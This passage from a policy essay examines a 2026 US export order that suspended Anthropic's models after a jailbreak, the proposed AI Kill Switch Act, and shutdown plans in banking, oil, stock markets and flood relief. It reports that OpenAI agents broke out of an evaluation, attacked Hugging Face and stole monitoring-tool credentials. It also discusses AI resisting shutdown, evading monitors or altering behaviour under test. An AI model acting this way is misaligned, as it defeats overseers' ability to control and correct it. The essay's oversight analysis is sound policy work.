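The letter imposed an export control. The department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export a particular product, and this letter required one before any foreign person could have access to either model. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export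 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported that it cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since a letter can name the feared users without describing the weakness they might exploit.

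The order concerned foreigners, but it cut off every user because US export law also covers foreign nationals inside the United States. Giving them controlled technology can count as an export to their country, which lawyers call a "deemed export", so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, and the order even covered its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. Its other models stayed available.

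It is still uncertain whether export law applies here. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights never left the United States and that customers abroad could only use the model on American servers. He also suggests in passing that a complete withdrawal may have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, but the company has given a practical reason that nobody seems to have refuted.

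The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. If those results are right, the order kept Chinese and Russian intelligence officers from something they could already get elsewhere. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company's reckless response to problems with the release had brought on the controls. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that both Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible, later told Congress that the decision rested on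 the government's own evaluation of the risks. Most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake.

On June 26 the department allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction on Anthropic's own foreign staff. On June 30, 18 days after the order, it removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Baran, the department relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

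The company also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems.

### What an agreed plan might have changed

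The government and Anthropic had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone withdraws a model. They had plenty of contact before the launch, so a lack of communication doesn't explain what happened.

Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the order. A jailbreak's score would depend on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Officials might have scored it higher, but the dispute would then have been about specific claims that a third laboratory could test. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developers whose models would be scored wrote the first draft.

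A plan could also have included a milder response. O'Brien and colleagues list removing one function from a model as a possible correction. Anthropic eventually did roughly this when it blocked the technique and passed the requests to an older model. The new filter took more than two weeks to build and check, but a cruder block on all cybersecurity requests might have been possible within hours. Customers could then have kept using Fable 5 for everything else while the two sides examined the evidence.

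In an afternoon's rehearsal, officials would probably have learned that they could not exclude foreigners without excluding everyone, and could then have decided whether they wanted to do that. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a narrower order possible, but every customer would have to prove their citizenship to prepare for an event that may never recur.

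Finally, neither the government nor Anthropic had said beforehand what would end such a suspension, so they negotiated a restart condition while the models were offline. A plan might have specified that access would return once government testers had failed to reproduce the technique against a new filter.

None of this would have settled whether the risk was worth taking. An administration that believed foreign spies were about to exploit a model could have set the plan aside, and export law would still have allowed it to act by letter. The episode does provide some good evidence about shutdowns, since a leading developer withdrew a new model from its customers in one evening, even though cloud companies also offered it. It provides less evidence about shutting down a model misbehaving inside the company, because the order concerned who could use the models and Anthropic has described only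 removing users' access.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Nearly six weeks after the order, on July 23, 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create a power designed for stopping AI systems. It would become binding only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

Lieu's July 13 draft gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It covers a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would update these definitions annually. Until then, the law would not cover a new company with a very capable model and few customers.

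Within 90 days, the secretary would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop running the model;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures are close to O'Brien and colleagues' corrections. The secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure too. Unlike SB 1047, the draft doesn't mention stopping a training run, although a regulator might interpret "shut down" to include it.

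Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the government could order a stop only after such an incident. The draft recognises four kinds: the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; it acts in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage; or there is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

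If the secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, the department may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department must then verify this itself, for example by inspecting the site or examining data from the company's systems. This check is valuable because a company can overlook a running copy, as OpenAI's staff did in July.

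A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that went a year without the required abilities could owe up to $730 million. There is no fine for a trivial or technical failure that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it.

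The draft requires companies to be able to shut down their models and to report incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to file a plan. An official could know that a company is able to shut down its model without knowing who would do it or which customers would be in danger. This would also make it hard for the official to judge what response was proportionate. The department could subpoena the company's documents, but these could include a shutdown plan only if the company had written one. The draft also doesn't say when an order ends or what a company must show before it restarts its model.

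The department also could not use the order as a precaution, because a finding that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is not a covered incident. If someone used the model to kill people, the department could act only after the tenth death, and only if it could show that the model's conduct had caused the deaths. The Amazon jailbreak would not have qualified either, so the government would probably have turned to export controls in June 2026 even if the act had been in force.

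The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not have counted, because the draft excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended where the agents broke out of it, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument too. Without the exclusion, the attack would fit the definition of lost control well, and OpenAI would have had to report it by August 4, 15 days after discovering its agents' involvement. Exempting tests makes sense because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, but legislators could keep that freedom and still require developers to report any test that affects outside systems.

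### The risks of involving government

Officials can use a power to stop a model for political ends. The June order went to one company in a private letter, and Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned him, objected that the administration was making major policy through such letters instead of through rules that apply to everyone, S&P Global reports. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports, and a later official could interpret that phrase to mean almost anything.

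There is no good evidence that officials used the order to punish Anthropic, and the commitments they obtained all concern security and releases. But they also cover future models, and the department can reimpose the controls whenever "circumstances change". The scheme for early access is nominally voluntary, but Kessler said other companies now know that his bureau has tools to use if they don't follow it.

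The Kill Switch Act would be an improvement in some respects, because it requires a specified kind of incident, a report to Congress and access to the courts. But its definition of lost control is so broad that an agent could meet it by pursuing a trivial goal its operator did not intend, without harming anyone. An official looking for a pretext would have many. The main protection would then be the requirement that a response be proportionate, which a court might take weeks to enforce.

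Officials can also be wrong. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the June order was hindering legitimate defensive work, Baran reports. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop, because testers can find a narrow jailbreak in any model. It nonetheless supports a legal power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. A mistaken order may also discourage later reports. Within days of Amazon's researchers finding a weakness, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a product. The next team to find one may hesitate to report it, and a developer may hesitate to tell officials about doubts over its own safeguards. Agreed levels of severity would reduce this fear, because a company would know which findings could lead to a shutdown.

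Sharing creates more places where secrets can leak. A government that tests models before release may hold details of their safeguards, the techniques that defeated those safeguards and perhaps the shutdown plan. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' submissions from public-records requests, but that wouldn't prevent theft. Officials can lower the risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions, which is one of the better arguments for resident inspectors.

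False assurance may be the hardest of these dangers to notice. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The tests concerned attempts to misuse the model, but customers could easily take the result to mean that the government considers the model safe. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards broadly. A test of customer safeguards also could not have revealed the danger behind the breaches that Anthropic disclosed a month later, which happened during evaluations. When officials approve a model or a plan, they should publish which dangers they examined, for how long and with what access, so that nobody mistakes a narrow test for a general one.

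## How plans agreed in advance have worked in other industries

AI developers began writing if-then plans only in 2023, but banks, oil companies, stock exchanges and relief agencies have relied on similar plans for longer. Real emergencies have tested several of those plans, and official reviews and academic studies describe how they performed.

### Living wills and Silicon Valley Bank

A large bank's "living will", formally a resolution plan, explains how the authorities could wind up the bank, sell it or keep it running under new management if it failed. It is the nearest equivalent to a shutdown plan for a widely used model, because a failed bank's customers still have to pay wages and bills the next day. In the United States, large banks file these plans with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over banks that fail. The trigger is a regulator's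 decision to close the bank.

California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, after a run by its depositors. The bank had filed its first living will 99 days earlier, and the FDIC had not finished reviewing it. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), FDIC staff found that the plan named no potential buyers for the bank or its parts and didn't cover crisis communication or how much cash the bank would need. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had no plan on file because its first was not due until June.

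The FDIC had caused part of this delay. It suspended the filing requirement in November 2018 while it considered changing the rules, and in January 2021 it lifted the suspension only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Without the suspension, Silicon Valley Bank would probably have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021, according to *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a review by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General.

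The plan was also late in reaching some of the people who needed it. One FDIC division leads the response when a very large bank fails, and another supplies many of the staff who carry out the closure. The second division only got access to Silicon Valley Bank's plan on March 9, the day before the bank closed.

The FDIC had planned for a large regional bank to fail slowly. In its model timeline, staff would begin detailed planning about 270 days before the failure and spend the last 90 days preparing the takeover. They had one day for that last stage at Silicon Valley Bank, two at Signature and four at First Republic, which failed on May 1, 2023. A senior FDIC official had told an advisory committee in November 2022 that a large regional bank would probably fail quickly, through a sudden loss of cash, but the FDIC's guidance still didn't prepare staff for failures at that speed.

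The two FDIC divisions had not rehearsed together either. Staff had discussed a possible failure of Signature in November 2022, but the exercise consisted of three questions and did not simulate a closure. By December they had a proposal for a full-scale simulation, but the FDIC had not run it when the banks failed. In the branch responsible for this planning, 28 of the 97 positions were vacant. During the failures, the divisions duplicated each other's work and confused the banks' employees by repeatedly requesting the same data.

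Some of the preparation did help, namely the parts that staff could use immediately. The FDIC had template legal documents for creating a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that it runs, and an established programme for finding executives. The bridge banks for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both opened for normal business on Monday, March 13.

Officials then set aside the normal rule for paying depositors. The law generally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which could have left customers with losses on deposits above the insured $250,000. The Treasury Secretary can make an exception after consulting the president, if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it. Both boards recommended it unanimously on Sunday, March 12, and the government announced that evening that it would protect every depositor. Later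 that month the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost $22.5 billion, including $19.2 billion for covering uninsured deposits. The law requires the FDIC to recover that part from the banking industry.

The officials feared that losses at these two banks would start runs at others. They may have been right, but Federal Reserve staff warned that a rescue could also make banks and depositors less careful in future. Neither review can show what would have happened without the exception, or whether a finished plan would have changed the decision. First Republic had filed its third plan, and the FDIC sold the bank the day it closed, without using the exception. This is only weak evidence that having a plan made the difference, because staff had also monitored the bank more closely for seven weeks, which gave them time to prepare.

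### Credit Suisse had a plan that nobody used

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse earned full marks for its resolution planning months before its larger rival, UBS, had to rescue it, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

In October 2022, customers were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day from Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023), blames their loss of confidence on repeated scandals, management errors and a badly executed strategy. FINMA had started meeting regularly with foreign regulators that summer. Together they worked on a "bail-in", in which the authorities cancel a failing bank's shares and turn its bonds into new shares, so that investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. FINMA valued the bank twice and drafted the legal order. By March 2023 it could have carried out the plan at five days'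 notice.

The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concludes that the bail-in of Credit Suisse was ready on Sunday, March 19. The bank would have reopened the next morning with new managers and capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a very large cushion. The Swiss government arranged a merger with UBS instead.

The Swiss authorities had considered a commercial merger alongside the bail-in and a government bailout, and had presented it to the foreign regulators as an alternative. But the merger was not part of the resolution plan. The authorities had not prepared to transfer all of Credit Suisse to a buyer during a resolution, because they thought the bank was too large and complex. The government had to issue an emergency decree to stop both banks' shareholders from voting on the deal. It also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses,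 after UBS bore the first 5 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders, who would have lost everything under the bail-in, received 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares, while investors in one class of the bank's bonds lost about 16 billion.

The authorities doubted that customers would return to Credit Suisse if it remained independent, however much capital it had. Other suggested reasons for avoiding a bail-in include how markets would react to losses for bondholders and the risk that the bail-in would go wrong. UBS ended the government's guarantee in August 2023, so taxpayers did not have to pay under it, but they had carried the risk for five months.

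The plan still had some value as a fallback. FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that it would have imposed the bail-in if the merger talks had failed. FINMA's chief executive, quoted by Swissinfo, said the preparations gave the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago". A government with a workable fallback doesn't have to accept whatever a buyer demands, although the published reviews don't establish that the fallback improved the terms of the merger.

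The Financial Stability Board considers its international framework sound, but it was assessing a standard it had written itself. Switzerland's Expert Group on Banking Stability was more cautious, writing that the merger had raised questions about whether the regime was viable. A parliamentary inquiry, quoted by niepelt.ch, found that the rules focused too heavily on Switzerland even though the bank operated worldwide. Nobody can know whether the bail-in would have worked. The bank's full marks measured how well it had prepared and were a poor guide to what officials would choose to do.

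### When falling capital forces the regulator to act

Both living wills left the main decisions to officials. American law also has a rule, "prompt corrective action", that was meant to give them much less choice. Congress introduced it in 1991 because regulators had waited too long to act during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American lenders failed. The rule requires regulators to take steadily harsher measures as a bank loses capital, which is roughly the owners' own money and absorbs losses before depositors are affected.

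GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) sets out the levels that applied during the financial crisis.

| Category | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Total capital below 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, or either of two narrower ratios below 4 percent | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Total capital below 6 percent, or either narrower ratio below 3 percent | The regulator takes stricter measures |
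| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity, the strictest measure of capital, at or below 2 percent of total assets | The regulator generally closes the bank within 90 days |

A bank moves down a category if it fails any one of the ratios, so strength on one measure can't make up for weakness on another. The only exception to the 90-day rule is that the bank's main regulator and the FDIC may agree on another course, but they must document why it would better limit the long-term cost to the insurance fund.

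This is close to what advocates of if-then commitments want, with published numerical thresholds, a series of responses and a deadline. The results were disappointing. From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of these categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the rule was supposed to prevent such losses in the vast majority of cases. At the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 banks were open, adequately capitalized and off the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule.

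The rule's main fault was its trigger, a fall in capital. A bank usually makes bad loans, loses income or mismanages its cash well before its capital falls, so by the time the rule applied, many banks were beyond saving. Nearly half of the 270 failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. A capital trigger would have had the same weakness at Credit Suisse, where capital stayed above the legal minimum until the bank collapsed.

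Regulators were free to act earlier, and often knew enough to do so. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But GAO found that regulators often took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before a bank failed or triggered the rule. In 2011 it recommended that they consider adding triggers for unsafe practices that appear before capital falls. Regulators raised some of the capital ratios in 2013 but never added those triggers.

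Bank regulators were again slow to act twelve years after that recommendation. Federal Reserve staff began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. GAO reports that the FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature Bank until the day before it failed.

The rule may still have helped, despite these figures. Some banks may have raised capital to avoid the trigger, and a bank that did so in time would not appear among the 569. Regulators also told GAO that the rule helped them to close banks in an orderly way. In an earlier review, GAO found that the number of undercapitalised banks fell from 1,235 in 1992, when regulators began applying the rule, to 14 in 2005, but it attributed part of the fall to a strong economy. No comparable group of American banks was exempt, so none of the reviews could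 isolate the rule's effect.

### BP's plan for an oil spill

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The year before, the federal government had approved BP's long spill-response plan for the region. The plan took effect once there was a spill, and the Coast Guard could overrule BP on how to respond.

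In its spill plan, BP considered a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day and claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000. The government later estimated that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at first, a quarter of that worst case, and 4.9 million in total. Skimming vessels collected about 3 percent of the oil, an average of fewer than 2,000 barrels a day. BP's recovery figure was the amount the machines could process in good conditions with oil in front of them, but the spilled oil was spread over a wide area of sea.

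The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate found other signs that nobody had read the plan critically. The plan discussed protecting walruses and sea otters, which don't live in the Gulf, because its writers had copied material from government websites. They had also used identical language to describe how spills of very different sizes would affect the shoreline. Journalists found that a scientist the plan listed as an expert had died in 2005. Congress learned at a hearing in June 2010 that other large oil companies had filed almost the same document, which also discussed walruses.

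More seriously, BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout quickly. Drilling a relief well takes months, so engineers had to design and try other methods while the oil was flowing. They sealed the well on July 15 with a specially built cap.

Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's spill response plan without help from agencies that knew more about spills and wildlife. In its 2011 report, the national commission on the spill recommended that the Coast Guard and the federal environmental and ocean agencies also review such plans. After the spill, oil companies built equipment for capping blown-out wells and kept it ready, and regulators began asking drillers to show that they had access to it.

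The gap between the claimed and actual oil recovery is good evidence that official approval had little to do with whether the plan would work. We can't tell from one accident how much oil a better plan would have kept out of the sea. The commission also put much of the blame on the mistakes that caused the blowout, and no response plan would have corrected those.

The American sociologist Lee Clarke described this kind of plan eleven years before the spill. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events they have almost no experience of, and the plans mainly reassure regulators, the public and often the organisations themselves that somebody is in control.

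Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying. He argued that they make an unfamiliar event look manageable by comparing it with a familiar one, for example by treating a vast spill as a larger version of a small one. Each step then seems reasonable, although nobody has shown that the steps work at the larger scale. Clarke chose cases in which the plans were unusually implausible, so his book doesn't show how common such plans are. It does suggest that reviewers could usefully ask what experience supports each claim in a plan, and BP had little to support its recovery figure.

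### Automatic halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges use a simple if-then plan. When share prices fall by a set percentage in a day, they stop trading. The halt, often called a circuit breaker, is meant to give investors time to take in information and arrange money before trading again.

At the start of 2016, China introduced a rule that stock trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7 percent. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the first limit and then, a few minutes after trading resumed, the second. The same thing happened on January 7, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The exchanges could not waive the rule that day, but the regulator suspended it that evening, after four days of trading.

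The regulator said the rule had not caused the fall in prices but had failed to calm the market, and blamed a "magnet effect". Investors who know trading is about to stop may hurry to sell while they can, which pushes prices towards the limit. The narrow gap between China's two limits probably made this worse, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day.

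*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, sets out the theory in a mathematical model. In the model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit, and the effect grows as the limit comes near. This shows only that the behaviour follows from certain assumptions about investors. Wong, Kong and Li found signs of the effect in detailed Chinese trading data, but the rule was in force so briefly that they had only a few days to study, and investors also had other reasons to sell on those days.

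Under rules set in advance, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, stop again at 13 percent, and end trading for the day at 20 percent. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the first limit on four days but never reached the second. It came closest on March 16, when it closed about 12 percent down.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and concluded in 2021 that the rule had worked as intended and that its limits needed no change. The group's members had helped to design and run the system, so they had a stake in the conclusion. The effect of the halts is also hard to isolate, because the group could not observe the same days without them and the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures during the same weeks. The evidence does show that the exchanges could stop and restart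 the whole market several times without a breakdown. The exchanges have since required important trading firms to take part in a test every year.

### Money sent before a flood

Relief agencies usually raise money after a disaster, so help can take weeks or months to arrive. In 2020 the United Nations tried a different method along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. It agreed in advance which forecast would trigger the funding, how much would be paid and which agencies would spend the money.

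The trigger for the flood payments had two stages. Agencies would prepare when a forecast showed severe flooding about ten days ahead, and release the money when a second forecast showed it about five days ahead. The first stage served as an alert level, giving staff time to check lists of recipients before payment was certain. Both forecasts crossed their thresholds in July. Officials did not have to debate again whether the flood was serious enough, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households.

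*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar households that the agency had meant to help but could not pay in time, largely for administrative reasons. Those who received the money were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. About three months later, they were also eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed less on costly terms.

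This is the best evidence from any of the four industries that a plan agreed beforehand helped people, because it is the only case with a direct comparison group. But nobody chose at random who would be paid, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also didn't include households that received the same amount after the flood, so although it shows that the money helped, it is less clear how much of the benefit came from sending it early.

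### What separated success from failure

| Case | Was the trigger measurable? | What was ready beforehand? | Who could override the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Partly; regulators judged when to close the bank | Legal templates, but no reviewed plan | The Treasury Secretary, with the FDIC and Federal Reserve |
| Credit Suisse | Partly; FINMA judged when the bank was no longer viable | A complete bail-in | The Swiss government |
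| Prompt corrective action | Yes, but it came too late | Powers to restrict or close a bank | The main regulator and the FDIC, if they agreed |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes, oil in the water | Far less working equipment than the plan claimed | The Coast Guard |
| Chinese trading halts | Yes, but the two limits were close together | An automatic halt | The regulator, which suspended the rule |
| American trading halts | Yes | An automatic halt | Nobody in the ordinary course of trading |
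| Bangladesh flood relief | Yes, and it came early | Money and lists of recipients | Few people, once the forecast crossed the limit |

A measurable trigger helped only if it gave people enough time to act. Banking regulators relied on capital ratios, which were precise but fell too late at many banks. A flood forecast was useful despite its uncertainty because it came early enough. An AI developer could repeat the regulators' mistake if it waits for a definite test result or a reportable injury before acting.

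The preparations that worked were concrete. Relief workers had money to send and American officials had legal documents to sign, whereas BP had a figure for oil recovery that nobody had tried to achieve. A drill in which a developer switches off a test copy of its model would show whether its shutdown plan is similarly concrete. American banking rules have moved toward this kind of testing. Since 2024 the FDIC has required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to have their capabilities tested periodically, including whether they can quickly assemble the data a buyer would need.

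Rehearsal matters for the same reason, although the evidence is weaker. The FDIC's watchdog attributes some of the confusion in 2023 to the lack of joint exercises. The Swiss had prepared closely with foreign regulators and were ready on time, but they also had months of warning. None of these cases allows a comparison between a trained team and an untrained one in the same emergency.

Automatic rules worked best when the response was small and easy to reverse. If an exchange stops trading for 15 minutes without good reason, investors lose a little time. If a predicted flood never comes, the $53 paid in advance has still gone to a poor family. Officials accepted automatic rules for these decisions. When the stakes were higher, they kept the power to override the rules, and they used it in Washington and in Bern, each time over a single weekend. An AI plan that automatically stops an internal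 test is therefore more likely to be followed than one that automatically withdraws a product used by millions.

Overriding a plan can be the right decision. Protecting all depositors may have prevented more bank runs, and China was probably right to drop a rule that was making things worse. But an override can serve the people who would lose most from the plan, and a developer under commercial pressure has a similar incentive to drop its promise. Recording who overrode the plan and why, as the 90-day rule for banks requires, at least lets others judge the decision afterwards.

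### Where the comparison with AI is weak

These industries had far more experience to learn from than AI developers do. GAO could study 295 bank failures that occurred in less than five years, and the Jamuna floods often enough for forecasters to compare their predictions with what happened. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that safety frameworks describe. Plans for such a catastrophe must therefore rely on comparisons with smaller events, which is the reasoning Clarke warned about.

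AI also changes faster than banking. A capital ratio means much the same from one year to the next, while a test of an AI model can become too easy within months. Even banks can outgrow their supervision. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, but it received its first rating under the rules for large banks only in 2022. Change can also interrupt planning. FINMA suspended its approval of UBS's recovery plan for two years while the bank absorbed Credit Suisse, according to FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*. An AI developer may release several new models in two years.

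The largest difference between AI and these industries is that an AI system may resist the plan or hide the evidence that would trigger it. A river doesn't respond to a forecast, but regulators have some experience with people who respond to oversight and triggers. FDIC staff told GAO that Signature's managers sometimes reported a problem as fixed when testing showed that it was not. Investors who rush to sell before a trading halt are also reacting to the trigger. A developer close to a threshold might similarly rush out a release before stricter rules apply.

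None of the other industries' plans had to work against the thing they were meant to stop, as an AI developer's plan might. A capable model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a bank examiner doesn't expect the accounts to change their own figures during an inspection. OpenAI's agents had stolen credentials for a monitoring tool before staff stopped them in July 2026.
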